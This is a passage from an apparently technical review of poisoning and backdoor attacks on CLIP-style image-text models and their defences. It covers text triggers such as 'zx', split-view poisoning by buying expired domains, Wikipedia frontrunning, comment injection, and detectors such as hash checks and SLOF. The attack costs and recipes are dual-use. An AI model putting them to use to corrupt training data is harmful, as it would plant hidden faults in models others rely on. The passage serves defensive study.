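It is less clear which encoder changes more when neither is frozen. Yang and colleagues measured the cosine distance between a clean and a poisoned model's embeddings of the same test items, with conflicting results. In the main comparison the image embeddings moved more, but in five repeated runs the text embeddings did, with an average distance of 0.103 against 0.094 for images, and a statistical test supports the larger change in text. With one caption per image instead of several, the image embeddings again moved more (0.047 against 0.044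 for text on the sheep data, and 0.064 against 0.047 on COCO). These averages cover all test items, most of which have nothing to do with the attack, so they may largely reflect incidental differences between two training runs. The freezing experiment is better evidence because it measures the attack itself.

Yao and colleagues built a backdoor triggered by text. They took 20 pictures of boats and paired each with five captions about other things, adding the rare word "zx" to every caption. The resulting 100 poisoned pairs were 0.01% of the one million training pairs. They trained a model from scratch on this data, then queried it with COCO captions containing "zx". On the CC3M sample, the top result was a boat for 92.66% of these queries, compared with 0.38% without an attack. With 50 boat pictures and the sentence "Please return high-quality results." as the trigger, the figure was 98.68%.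 The attacks were weaker on the YFCC sample, at 70.62% and 79.10%.

As with targeted poisoning, the choice of captions mattered. Randomly chosen captions with the same triggers reached only 72.13% and 64.41% on CC3M. But the attacker doesn't need the top result for every query, and 50 to 75 poisoned pairs were enough to put a boat in the top five more than 80% of the time.

Yao and colleagues point out that a caption usually survives copying intact, while compression or cropping can damage an image patch. But an attacker who controls only images can't plant a trigger in the caption. A text trigger also has to appear in a query to work. Few people will type "zx" by accident, so that trigger is mainly useful to someone who writes the query or can influence the software that writes it. A polite sentence is more likely to appear in a query without the attacker's help.

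Xiang and colleagues replicated this attack and concluded that poisoned captions don't leave a reusable fault in the text encoder. Their evidence is weak because the replication barely worked, so it can't show where a working attack is stored. It put the target in the top five for only 7.5% of the queries in its own kind of test, and the best of eight variants reached 21.5%. Yao and colleagues report 98.87% and 99.81% for the same measure on CC3M, though the two teams used different test pictures, which may account for some of the gap. In the encoder swap, the fully poisoned model scored 0.0009 and the clean one 0.0013, so there was no effect to trace to either encoder.

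In another of the audit's tests, Xiang and colleagues checked whether the trigger would move the target up when the copy reordered a list. The target was already first in 98.5% of lists without the trigger, so the trigger could have raised that share by at most 1.5 percentage points. With the trigger, the share fell to 96%. In BadTextTower's version of the test, the share started at 3.5%, which left much more room for an increase.

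The original results, however, show that at least part of the fault must be in the text encoder. Adding "zx" to a query does not change the images being searched, so only the text encoder can cause a difference in the results. The model also did not return boats for every query, since its clean accuracy was 32.03%, close to the 33.43% of an unpoisoned model. It is still unknown whether the fault would persist with a different image encoder, because nobody has tested the swap on a working copy.

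### Chat models built on an image encoder

Many chat models that accept pictures contain the image encoder of a CLIP-style model. LLaVA-1.5, an open model, is typical. Its encoder divides a 336 × 336 pixel picture into squares of 14 × 14 pixels and outputs 576 vectors, one per square. A small network called a projector converts these vectors into inputs for the language model, which writes the answer. The system doesn't include CLIP's text encoder, so a fault only in that encoder can't affect the chat model.

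A backdoor in an image encoder can severely degrade a model that uses it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) tested LLaVA with an encoder altered to ruin its answers rather than produce a chosen one. With the trigger in the picture, LLaVA's score for describing COCO images, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 91.2 to 2.4. Its accuracy on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, fell from 78.5% to 0.5%. Without the trigger, the altered model scored 95.6 and 77.6%, so ordinary tests would not have raised suspicion. The attack took two hours, but it required direct access to the encoder, which an attacker who can only poison scraped data does not have.

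Other backdoors enter when developers teach the chat model to answer questions. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) assumes an attacker who fine-tunes the chat model on poisoned examples, each with a picture, a question and an answer. *Context-Shielded Backdoor Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a training set of 6,000 captioned pictures, 5% of them poisoned. Its main set-up trains only the projector and freezes the image encoder and language model, so any backdoor must lie in the projector, and replacing the image encoder with a clean copy of itself would not remove it.

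None of these three experiments starts with a CLIP-style model that learned its backdoor from scraped pairs. The linear probe is the closest comparison, because a chat model's projector is also trained on clean examples to use the output of an already trained image encoder. If the comparison holds, a strong patch backdoor would probably affect the chat model, while a partly learned one might not.

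Two differences call for caution about the comparison. First, a probe uses the single embedding that CLIP training matched with captions, but the projector uses hundreds of vectors from inside the encoder. He et al. found that patch triggers mainly affect attention heads in the last layer, so the effect may depend on which layer supplies those vectors. Second, a chat model writes free text instead of choosing from a list of labels. Even if the backdoor reaches the chat model, it might describe a patched photograph of a dog in a confused way without ever using the word "basketball".

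## How poisoned pairs could enter a scraped dataset

Most of the experiments described so far start with the poisoned pairs already in the training data. Carlini and colleagues note that a very large literature does the same, and they ask whether an attacker could get the pairs in. Before the maintainers compile a dataset's list of image addresses, an attacker can publish pages and hope that a crawler collects them. Once the list is public, the attacker can instead change the images at the listed addresses. The second approach involves less guesswork because anyone can see from the list which addresses its users will visit.

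### What a web address guarantees

A published list of image links does not ensure that users will download the same pictures the maintainers saw, because whoever runs the server at a listed address can change what it returns at any time.

The person running the server can change too, because people lease domain names through registrars, and if the holder stops paying, anyone else can take the name. Old links and lists still point to it, so the new holder receives the old one's visitors. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier cases in which people bought expired domains to spread malware, take over email addresses or show advertisements. Software distribution has a similar weakness. Maven Central, a repository of Java code, grants publishing rights to whoever proves control of the matching domain. According to *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026), someone who registers an expired domain could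 therefore release malicious versions of packages that other programs already depend on.

A site can serve unreliable content to a crawler even when its owner hasn't changed. Alden (2026), in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*, describes a free program that site owners use to feed AI scrapers made-up text instead of the site's real content. These owners want to make scraping unprofitable, and they serve fake text, not fake images.

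Split-view poisoning means replacing the image at a listed URL after the dataset's maintainers have indexed it and before users download it, so that maintainers and users see different versions of the same dataset. Because the swap happens after the maintainers have run their filters, the new image escapes them unless users repeat the checks. LAION's similarity filter, for example, tested only the original image.

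### Expired domains in 2022 and 2023

Carlini and colleagues measured how much poisoning a buyer could do with expired domains alone. In May and August 2022, they looked up every domain in seven image-text datasets and three celebrity-face datasets, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups reported that it did not exist, and as buyable if a registrar also offered it for sale. They excluded domains that speculators were reselling.

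The table shows five of the image-text datasets. The last two columns assume that a buyer has $1,000 and first buys the domains that hold the most images per dollar. The image counts are calculated from the percentages.

| Dataset | Pairs | On expired domains | Share for $1,000 | Images for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M (2018) | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M (2021) | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | about 14,000 |
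| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

About 2.9 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.71% of the dataset, were on expired domains. The share is generally higher in older datasets and reaches 6.48% for PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces.

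Carlini and colleagues say that, at July 2023 prices, less than $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of each dataset. They are most specific about LAION-400M and COYO-700M. The claim looks less secure for LAION-2B-en, since their table lists only "at least 0.01%" even for $1,000. That percentage is about 330 images in CC3M and about 40,000 in LAION-400M, twice as many as the training experiment on LAION-400M used for all 20 targets.

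A dataset can be vulnerable to poisoning on the day it is released. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on its release date, 30 August 2022, and found that they could have gained control of 0.1% of its images by buying expired domains for less than $1,000. Its makers had spent nearly a year collecting the data, long enough for some of the domains collected earliest to expire before the release.

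Carlini and colleagues' figures do not include attackers who break into a working website, pressure its owner or alter unencrypted traffic on its way to the user. The figures also date from 2022 and 2023, and the lists and the state of the domains may have changed since.

### Who was still downloading

Buying a domain to poison a dataset matters only if people still download the images from the original links. A laboratory that saved its copy of LAION-400M in 2021 can keep training on it without being affected by domains bought later.

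For each of the ten datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains, the three that held the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. Their server answered every image request with a "not found" error, which downloading tools skip, so the experiment poisoned no data.

The server received about 15 million requests a month, so the researchers had to separate dataset downloads from requests by search engines and other crawlers. They counted an internet address as downloading a dataset if, within a given period, it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on the six domains, including at least one from each domain, and at least half of its requests to those domains were for images in the dataset. An ordinary crawler would be unlikely to visit six unrelated sites and request just the images on the list.

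For CC3M, 2,401 internet addresses made about 51,000 image requests a month, and 64 of them met both conditions. The paper's summary table lists at least 29 monthly downloads for CC3M, 10 for LAION-400M and 7 for LAION-2B-en. The paper does not explain why the CC3M figure is lower in the table. The order of the requests supports the method. Many visitors requested images from Conceptual 12M, CC3M's larger relative, in exactly the random order in which the dataset lists them, some over a few hours and others over several weeks.

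Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. The paper gives the logging period as six months in one place and twelve in another, so the monthly average could be anywhere from about 67 to 133. The true number of downloads is probably higher, because the method misses people who spread a download over several IP addresses or download only a subset of a dataset. One such subset is LAION-Aesthetics, which takes almost all its images from LAION-2B-en and so can include its poisoned URLs.

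A count of 800 downloads doesn't establish how many models were poisoned, because some users may never have trained a model and the logs don't record what the others did with the images.

### Working with other people's captions

The buyer of an expired domain can't write captions, and nobody outside the project can add or remove addresses on the list. The attack therefore depends on finding enough existing captions that mention the target label.

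In a dataset of 400 million pairs, it can be easy to find suitable captions on expired domains. For the ten object labels in their training experiment, Carlini and colleagues found all the captions they needed on expired domains that together cost no more than $1,000.

However, they chose classes that had enough captions, and many classes have too few. Yao and colleagues found that over half of the ImageNet classes appear in at most about 30 captions per million. At 30 per million, LAION-400M would contain about 12,000 captions for a class. If these were spread evenly across domains, only about 90 would be on expired domains, and about six on the domains an attacker could buy for $1,000. In practice, captions cluster by domain. A defunct shop's domain may have thousands of pictures of one kind of product, which would give an attacker plenty of captions for that product and none for anything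 else.

The shortage is worse in small datasets. The *CleanCLIP* experiments used 1,500 CC3M captions that contained the word "banana". At CC3M's average rate of 1.04%, about 16 of those pairs would have images on expired domains, far fewer than the 75 pairs in the smallest backdoor that clearly worked. An attacker who doesn't need a particular label can look for the one with the most pairs on expired domains.

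### Getting in before the list exists

An attacker who publishes a web page controls both the image and its caption, but a crawler must find the page and the dataset's filters must accept the pair. The attacker can improve the odds of inclusion by posting on other people's sites.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a web page would end up in a language model's training data. They split the journey into stages and multiplied the probabilities:

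$$
P(\text{include}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{text extracted}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{page passes filters}} \approx 0.0013
$$

The first figure comes from 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, which is also LAION's source. For the other two, they replaced real comments in archived pages with their own text and ran standard extraction and filtering software, without posting anything on live sites. At a probability of 0.13%, an attacker would need to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the finished data. They consider that feasible with automated commenting.

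Those odds are probably too favourable to the attacker. The first factor treats every page with a comment section as open, although some sites require an account or review comments before they appear. The estimate also concerns text, whereas LAION's pipeline collects image tags with alt-text, and many comment forms don't accept images. Graf and colleagues show that an attacker doesn't need to buy a domain to reach a web scrape, but the chance of planting an image-caption pair through comments is unknown.

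Carlini and colleagues describe an attack called frontrunning, which targets datasets built from scheduled snapshots instead of lists of links. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but the site publishes full copies of itself twice a month and processes the articles in a predictable order. Someone who edits an article just before it is copied can get the change into the permanent copy even if an editor soon reverses it. Carlini and colleagues used 18 months of editing records to estimate conservatively that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles, ignoring bans and limits on how fast one person can edit. They studied only article text, but a wiki editor can often change both a picture and its caption, so an attacker could control both in an image-text dataset built from such snapshots.

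### The search for real attacks

Carlini and colleagues also checked whether anyone had already carried out split-view poisoning. They looked for domains that had changed hands since the dataset's release and now served different images.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a search for signs of this attack in CC3M, for which the original image files were available. The search covered domains with more than ten images and looked for any that had changed hands and now served different images. Only one domain had changed hands and served pictures that no longer resembled the originals. A speculator had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. When the search counted any change to the files, two more domains appeared to match, but their original owners had let the registrations lapse, renewed them, and re-encoded the images.

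For LAION-400M, the researchers had only the CLIP embeddings of the original images, so they compared these with embeddings of the images they downloaded in April and August 2022. They counted an image as changed if the similarity fell below 0.99. By August, 183 million images had changed, and 4.2 million of the 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image. They examined a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious.

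This is reasonable evidence against a large, crude attack on either dataset before late 2022, but weak evidence against a small one. An attack with 1,000 images would account for about one in 183,000 of the changed images in LAION-400M, and the manual check covered only about one in a thousand of the affected domains. The CC3M search skipped domains with ten images or fewer. Both searches would also miss an attacker who broke into a site without buying it, showed the poisoned image only to certain visitors, or published false pairs before the maintainers compiled the list. In LAION-400M, a small trigger patch on an otherwise unchanged photograph might have left the similarity above 0.99.

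The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists three documented targets of poisoning: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Google's Gmail spam filter and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. All three kept learning from material that users sent in, so the attackers could watch the system and adapt. Someone who poisons a scraped dataset, by contrast, has to act before training, often without knowing who will use the data.

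Some reports can make attacks on web datasets seem better documented than they are. A primer by the Israeli research institute INSS (2026) lists the 2023 work on Wikipedia and LAION among "real-world" cases, although Carlini and colleagues changed only their own local copies. Microsoft (2026) observed many real attempts at what it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, but these plant instructions in an assistant's memory, for example through a "Summarize with AI" button on a web page, and don't alter training data. The Poison Fountain project openly tries to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers. Futurism reported its launch in January 2026 and described its aims and the harm it might do at a large enough scale, but not damage to any actual model.

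None of these is a confirmed attack on an image-text scrape. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical". This fairly describes what researchers have demonstrated. It is much harder to establish how often anyone has tried it, because a successful attack gives the model's developer no reason to investigate.

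### Checking images against a hash

A cryptographic hash can stop split-view poisoning. The hash function $H$ turns a file into a short number that serves as a fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard function, changing a single pixel produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one. The maintainers publish $h_i = H(x_i)$ alongside each address, and the user's software keeps a downloaded image $x_i'$ only if

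$$
H(x_i') = h_i
$$

The hash has to cover the image itself. LAION first released hashes of the address and caption text for its five-billion-pair collection, which did not protect the images. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, SHA-256 hashes of the images were added to six image-text datasets by the time a security conference accepted the paper in 2024: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of the five-billion-pair collection. COYO-700M had only the weaker perceptual hashes described below. Three web datasets released in 2023, after the attack was public, had none.

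Published hashes help only if downloaders check them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. The image-text datasets are in a better position because one tool, img2dataset, accounted for about three-quarters of the requests to the purchased domains. Carlini and colleagues added optional hash checking to it.

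A hash also shows only that an image hasn't changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker published a poisoned pair before the maintainers indexed it, its image passes the check. Adding hashes years after a dataset's release carries a similar risk, unless someone kept a copy of the original images.

The main obstacle to using a hash check is that it rejects many harmless images. Websites resize pictures, recompress them or replace them with sharper versions, and any of these changes the hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the first CC3M download from 2018 with one from 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were unchanged. A strict check would therefore have discarded 1.8 million available images, leaving a third of the original dataset, to stop an attack that used perhaps a few hundred images. LAION-400M's maintainers made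 their hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to many people preferring an accurate model to a secure one.

Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar fingerprints, so a resized photograph still matches. But an attacker can exploit that tolerance by adjusting the pixels of a poisoned image until its fingerprint matches the original's. Researchers have repeatedly fooled perceptual hashes in this way. A clean-label backdoor may not even need this adjustment, because the hashes are designed to ignore minor changes such as a small patch on the original photograph.

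Maintainers could avoid the problem by storing and distributing the images themselves, as the makers of YFCC100M did with their openly licensed photographs. Carlini and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a general web scrape because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

The conference's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning exposes no flaw in established security methods, since it works only where standard integrity checks are absent. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked such checks. Both points are sound. The checks would prevent the attack in principle, but using them means losing enough data that many users have a reason not to.

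### What official guidance recommends

As a basic check, NIST recommends that the provider publish cryptographic hashes and that the downloader verify the data against them. It says filtering may also remove poisoned examples, but warns that finding them in a large training set may be very difficult.

The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance tells users to discard any item that fails the hash check, and asks dataset compilers to periodically download their own lists again, review any changes, and remove or flag altered items. These reviews could restore some harmless images that a strict check rejects, because the maintainers could approve the new versions and publish new hashes. But with 183 million changed images in LAION-400M alone, software would have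 to do nearly all of the reviewing.

NSA's advice to add clean training data, so that it outnumbers the poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them, fits the evidence on CLIP-style models less well. This would work if an attack needed to poison a fixed share of the data, but Carlini and Terzis's backdoor experiments give some reason to doubt that.

Hashes can't protect a fresh crawl, because there is no earlier, trusted version to compare it with. The agencies instead repeat Carlini and colleagues' idea of trusting an image-caption pair only if it appears on many different websites. An attacker would have to control many sites, but the rule would also throw out every legitimate picture that appears only once. It could also favour the wrong pairs, since the repeated birthday cake pictures that may have created an accidental backdoor in CC3M would pass if they came from different sites.

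The agencies' last and strictest recommendation is that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly should not use it until some kind of trust infrastructure exists.

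## Finding poisoned pairs before training

A hash shows only that an image hasn't changed, so anyone who trains on a fresh crawl has to judge the pairs by their content. To remove noise, dataset builders already delete duplicates, drop pairs whose image and caption don't match, and sometimes replace web captions with machine-written ones. Each step should also remove some poisoned pairs. Researchers have also built detectors specifically for poisoned pairs, and the best-tested one flags images whose neighbours in embedding space are unusually far away.

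### Duplicates and mismatched pairs

Duplicate removal should work best against targeted poisoning, which attaches many captions to one photograph. A tool that keeps only one copy of each image would reduce an attack with 50 false pairs to one, fewer than the three that sometimes worked for Carlini and Terzis. The tool would have to recognise near copies as well as exact ones. A backdoor should survive because its patch appears on a different photograph each time. These expectations are based on how the attacks work, not on measurements. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the *TraceGuard* experiments, which compare many defences, include duplicate removal.

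A similarity filter scores each pair with an existing CLIP-style model and drops the pairs with the lowest scores. Bansal and colleagues explain that this should catch false pairs because a model trained on clean data has not learned the attacker's association. Such a model gives a low score to a patched photograph of a dog paired with a caption about bananas.

The *TraceGuard* experiments support this for simple attacks. On a sample of 100,000 CC3M pairs, a similarity filter caught 97.4% of the poisoned pairs from a patch backdoor and all of those from a targeted attack, while discarding just under 5% of the clean pairs. After filtering, the targeted attack no longer worked. But the filter caught only 26.3% of the pairs from BadCLIP++, a backdoor attack designed for stealth, and 1.1% of those from the concept-based attack by Hu and colleagues. In the concept-based test it also discarded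 5.1% of the clean pairs, so deleting as many pairs at random would have caught more of the poison. A backdoor with truthful captions should also pass the filter, because a photograph of a banana with a patch in the corner still matches the word "banana".

Removing most of the poisoned pairs may not be enough to stop an attack. In 2023, Yang and colleagues used their knowledge of which pairs were poisoned to set a filter's threshold so that it discarded 75% or 85% of them. Targeted attacks still succeeded 53.84% of the time. If an attacker gives a photograph 50 false captions, removing 85% of them leaves seven or eight.

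In 2024, Yang and colleagues named two further requirements: a clean pretrained model and a threshold that removes the poison without losing much clean data. The first is hard to meet because most available models were also trained on unreviewed web pages.

### Machine-written captions

A captioning model writes its text from the picture alone, so replacing a false caption with a generated one should break the link the attacker wanted. The dog photograph captioned as a basketball would get a caption about a dog. In a backdoor attack, patched photographs of dogs, bridges and kitchens would get captions describing what they show, so the patch would no longer be associated with any particular caption. Replacing the captions would also delete a text trigger such as "zx".

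Replacing captions again fails against truthfully captioned backdoors. The new caption for a patched banana still mentions a banana, so the patch stays associated with the target label. The captioning model could also have a backdoor, since many such models contain a CLIP-style image encoder. If a developer replaces only half the captions, about 150 of 300 poisoned pairs keep their false text, twice as many as Bansal and colleagues needed for a strong backdoor.

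*TraceGuard* tests VDC (Versatile Data Cleanser), which uses a multimodal language model to check whether the picture and the text agree. VDC is related to caption replacement, which the paper does not test. VDC caught 98.4% of the pairs poisoned with the patch backdoor but also discarded 31% of the clean pairs. On targeted poisoning, it caught 32% of the poisoned pairs and again discarded 31% of the clean ones, which is no better than chance.

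These filters are better suited to random caption errors than to poisoning. A few thousand wrong captions left in a large dataset pull the model in different directions and largely cancel out, but a few dozen remaining poisoned pairs all pull it in the same direction. An attacker can also download the public model that a filter uses, score candidate pairs and publish only those that pass. LAION published its threshold along with its method, so an attacker can look up the score needed to pass its filter.

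### Images with distant neighbours

Huang and colleagues presented their detector at ICLR 2025. It relies on the finding that poisoned images have sparse neighbourhoods, meaning that even their nearest neighbours in a random sample of the training data are far away.

The defender first trains a CLIP-style model as usual on all the suspect data. The detector then uses the model's embeddings to measure the distance from each training image to the images and captions in a random batch of 2,048 pairs, and converts these distances into a score. The defender discards the pairs with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

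One way to compute the score is the simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF. Let $d_k(q)$ be the distance from an image $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, and let $N_k(q)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours. Then

$$
\text{SLOF}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}
$$

Suppose $k = 3$, and the suspect image is 0.6 away from its third-nearest neighbour. For its three neighbours, the same distance is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing 0.6 by each of these gives 3, 2 and 1.5, which average about 2.2, so the suspect's surroundings are about twice as sparse as those of its neighbours. An ordinary image with a distance of 0.3, whose neighbours have distances of 0.25, 0.3 and 0.35, scores about 1.0.

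Dividing by the neighbours' distances helps keep clean images of rare subjects from being mistaken for poisoned ones. A photograph of an unusual fish may be far from all other images, but its score stays close to 1 if its nearest neighbours are about as far from their own neighbours.

SLOF compares distances, although the quantity of interest is density, meaning how many points a region holds for its size. The relation between the two depends on dimension. When points spread evenly over a flat surface, doubling the distance between them cuts the density to a quarter. In three-dimensional space, it cuts the density to an eighth. Dimensionality-aware outlier detection, or DAO, corrects for this by raising each ratio to a power:

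$$
\text{DAO}_k(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(q)} \left(\frac{d_k(q)}{d_k(o)}\right)^{\text{LID}(o)}
$$

Here $\text{LID}(o)$ is the local intrinsic dimensionality around neighbour $o$, an estimate of how quickly the number of points grows with distance from $o$. If the number of points within distance $r$ grows as $r^m$, the dimensionality is $m$. SLOF is the special case in which the dimensionality is 1 everywhere. If it were 2 around all three neighbours in the example, the terms would be 9, 4 and 2.25, and the score would rise from about 2.2 to 5.1.

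The correction makes little difference in practice. For the patch backdoor on a ResNet-50, the two scores separated poisoned from clean images equally well, and the plain distance $d_k(q)$ did almost as well.

### How accurately it detects each attack

Huang and colleagues measure accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. The table gives their results on CC3M for SLOF and two earlier detectors designed for supervised learning. The poison rates shown are for ResNet-50. Those for ViT-B/16 are the same except for the patch, which has a rate of 0.1%.

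| Attack | Poison rate | Anti-Backdoor Learning, ResNet-50 | Cognitive Distillation, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ResNet-50 | SLOF, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 27.86% | 97.17% | 99.86% | 96.42% |
| Patch with truthful captions | 0.07% | 63.50% | 48.68% | 97.10% | 71.48% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 61.69% | 98.33% | 99.61% | 97.71% |
| Warping | 0.1% | 56.07% | 99.19% | 99.85% | 96.59% |
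| Blended picture | 0.1% | 60.07% | 99.64% | 99.88% | 88.43% |
| Faint stripes | 0.1% | 56.88% | 99.06% | 99.69% | 97.33% |
| Three triggers, three labels | 0.1% | 53.24% | 95.33% | 98.74% | 86.16% |
| Targeted poisoning | 0.01% | 55.37% | 99.99% | 99.96% | 98.51% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning treats examples with a low training loss as suspicious, because supervised models learn backdoors quickly. In CLIP training, a pair's loss also depends on the other pairs in the batch, so it is a noisy signal. For the patch backdoor, the detector did worse than guessing, which means poisoned pairs tended to have a higher loss than clean ones. Yang and colleagues likewise observed that a model is slower to match false pairs at first.

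Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same output from the model. It came close to SLOF on most attacks against ResNet-50, but failed when the captions were truthful. The defender also has to know whether a small or a large part indicates a backdoor. In supervised learning a small part does, but Huang and colleagues found the opposite for CLIP and reversed the rule. The reversed rule had an AUC of only 8.40% for the patch on ViT-B/16, where the original rule would have worked much better.

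SLOF was also less reliable on the transformer. The plain distance beat it on five of ten attacks, including the blended picture, where it reached 99.68%. The worst result, 71.48% for truthful captions, partly reflects a failed attack, since that backdoor worked on only 19% of triggered images. A model that has not learned a trigger would not be expected to separate the images that carry it. Huang and colleagues suggest using a ResNet-50 for detection, even if the final model will use a different encoder.

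Results on larger or different datasets were mixed. With a ResNet-50 and Conceptual 12M, SLOF reached 99.50% on the patch and 89.73% on truthful captions. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned images from Reddit, it reached 93.74% on the patch and 89.25% on truthful captions.

Even a detector with a high AUC can raise many false alarms when poison is rare. To catch 95% of the patch backdoor's images on ResNet-50, SLOF has to flag 0.25% of the clean ones. In a copy of CC3M with 2.3 million pairs, that is about 5,750 clean images for fewer than 220 poisoned ones. When the poisoned images have truthful captions, SLOF has to flag 11.23% of the clean images, or about 258,000. The 5% of poisoned images it misses would still number about 80, roughly as many as the 75 falsely captioned images Bansal and colleagues used to create a backdoor.

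### Retraining on what remains

Because a defender doesn't know the poison rate, Huang and colleagues removed the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retrained a ResNet-50 model on the rest. They tested this on nine attacks. In seven of them, the attack success rate fell to below 1%, from initial values between 67.3% and 100%. It fell from 78.7% to 9.6% for the colour filter, and from 74.7% to 15.0% for three triggers with three target labels. For the patch alone, removing 1% of the data was enough.

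Clean accuracy started at 16% to 17% and changed by between −1.0 and +0.5 percentage points. Removing 230,000 pairs apparently did little harm, though a model this inaccurate is not a sensitive test. The targeted attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero, but that result comes from a single photograph with about 230 false captions and doesn't show that the detector would find a photograph with only three.

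The detection scores don't easily explain the colour filter's remaining success, since SLOF could catch 95% of the images with that filter while flagging only 0.27% of the clean ones. A few missed images may have a disproportionate effect. An experiment in *TraceGuard* with captions made by the method of Yao and colleagues also suggests this. TraceGuard's detector caught more than 90% of the poisoned pairs, but removing only those lowered the attack's success rate from 81.16% to 78.98%, while removing every poisoned pair lowered it to 1.55%.

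Scoring CC3M takes about 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 GPUs, or one GPU-hour. On the same hardware, Anti-Backdoor Learning takes 4.1 hours and Cognitive Distillation takes 11.2. These times exclude the first training run, which takes about 100 GPU-hours. The second run takes nearly as many, so cleaning the data roughly doubles the compute needed for training. At the same speed, scoring 400 million pairs would take about 170 GPU-hours, while training on them might take roughly 16,000.

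### Why a cluster can look isolated

Carlini and Terzis found that triggered images lie close together. A detector can still find such an image by its isolation, which seems contradictory because an image inside a tight cluster should have near neighbours.

This happens because the batch is small and random. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains 0.2 poisoned images on average. When the detector scores a triggered image, the rest of the cluster is usually outside the batch, so the neighbours it finds are clean images far away. Huang and colleagues calculate that if one pair in a batch of 1,024 is poisoned, the chance that the other 1,023 are all clean is $0.9999^{1023}$, or about 90%.

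When several triggered images fall into the same batch, the result depends on $k$. Suppose there are six, each 0.2 away from the others and 0.9 away from everything else. With $k = 3$, the third-nearest neighbour of each is another triggered image at 0.2, so the neighbourhood looks dense. With $k = 16$, only five neighbours can be triggered images, so the sixteenth is a clean image at 0.9 and the neighbourhood looks sparse.

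Huang and colleagues tested the patch at higher poison rates, with $k = 16$. The second column of the table is the poison rate multiplied by the batch size.

| Poison rate | Triggered images per batch | AUC, SLOF | AUC, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 99.86% | 99.75% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 102 | 99.87% | 100% |
| 10% | 205 | 63.00% | 95.39% |

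At 10%, SLOF was not much better than guessing. Raising $k$ to 256, more than the number of triggered images in a batch, restored its performance to 99.99%.

By this count, SLOF should have started to fail at about 1%, where a batch contains more than 16 triggered images, but it still worked at 5%. One possible reason is that the experiments ran on four GPUs, and each GPU may have compared images only within its own quarter of the batch. In that case, each GPU would have seen about 26 triggered images at a rate of 5% and about 51 at 10%.

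An attacker is very unlikely to control 5% of a web scrape, but the same reasoning suggests that a defender could cause this kind of failure by comparing each image with all of CC3M instead of a small batch. Each of 230 triggered images would then have 229 others as possible neighbours, and with $k = 16$ its nearest neighbours would probably all be triggered images. Huang and colleagues use small batches to save computing time, but the method's success at $k = 16$ may also depend on the small batches.

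### The birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on CC3M without adding any poison and checked the top-ranked images by hand. Some were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available", which websites return after deleting a picture. The dataset still pairs these placeholders with the original captions. A model learns nothing useful from such pairs, which helps explain why removing 10% of the data did so little harm.

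The other anomaly was a set of 798 birthday cake pictures with the same caption. At that frequency, a batch of 2,048 pairs contains fewer than one cake on average, so each cake can look as isolated as a triggered image. A filter based on image-caption similarity would probably keep these pairs, because the caption describes the picture. A tool that deletes near-duplicate images might have removed most of them.

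To test whether models had learned the cakes as a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted a method called Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from a finished model. It looks for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$ that can be applied to any image $x$:

$$
x' = m \odot \Delta + (1-m) \odot x
$$

The mask's value at each pixel, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. Over 250 steps, the search adjusts the mask and the pattern to move the embedding of $x'$ towards the cake caption's embedding, and it penalizes large masks and abrupt changes between pixels. This produced the two cake-like patterns, one from their own model and one from the model OpenCLIP released.

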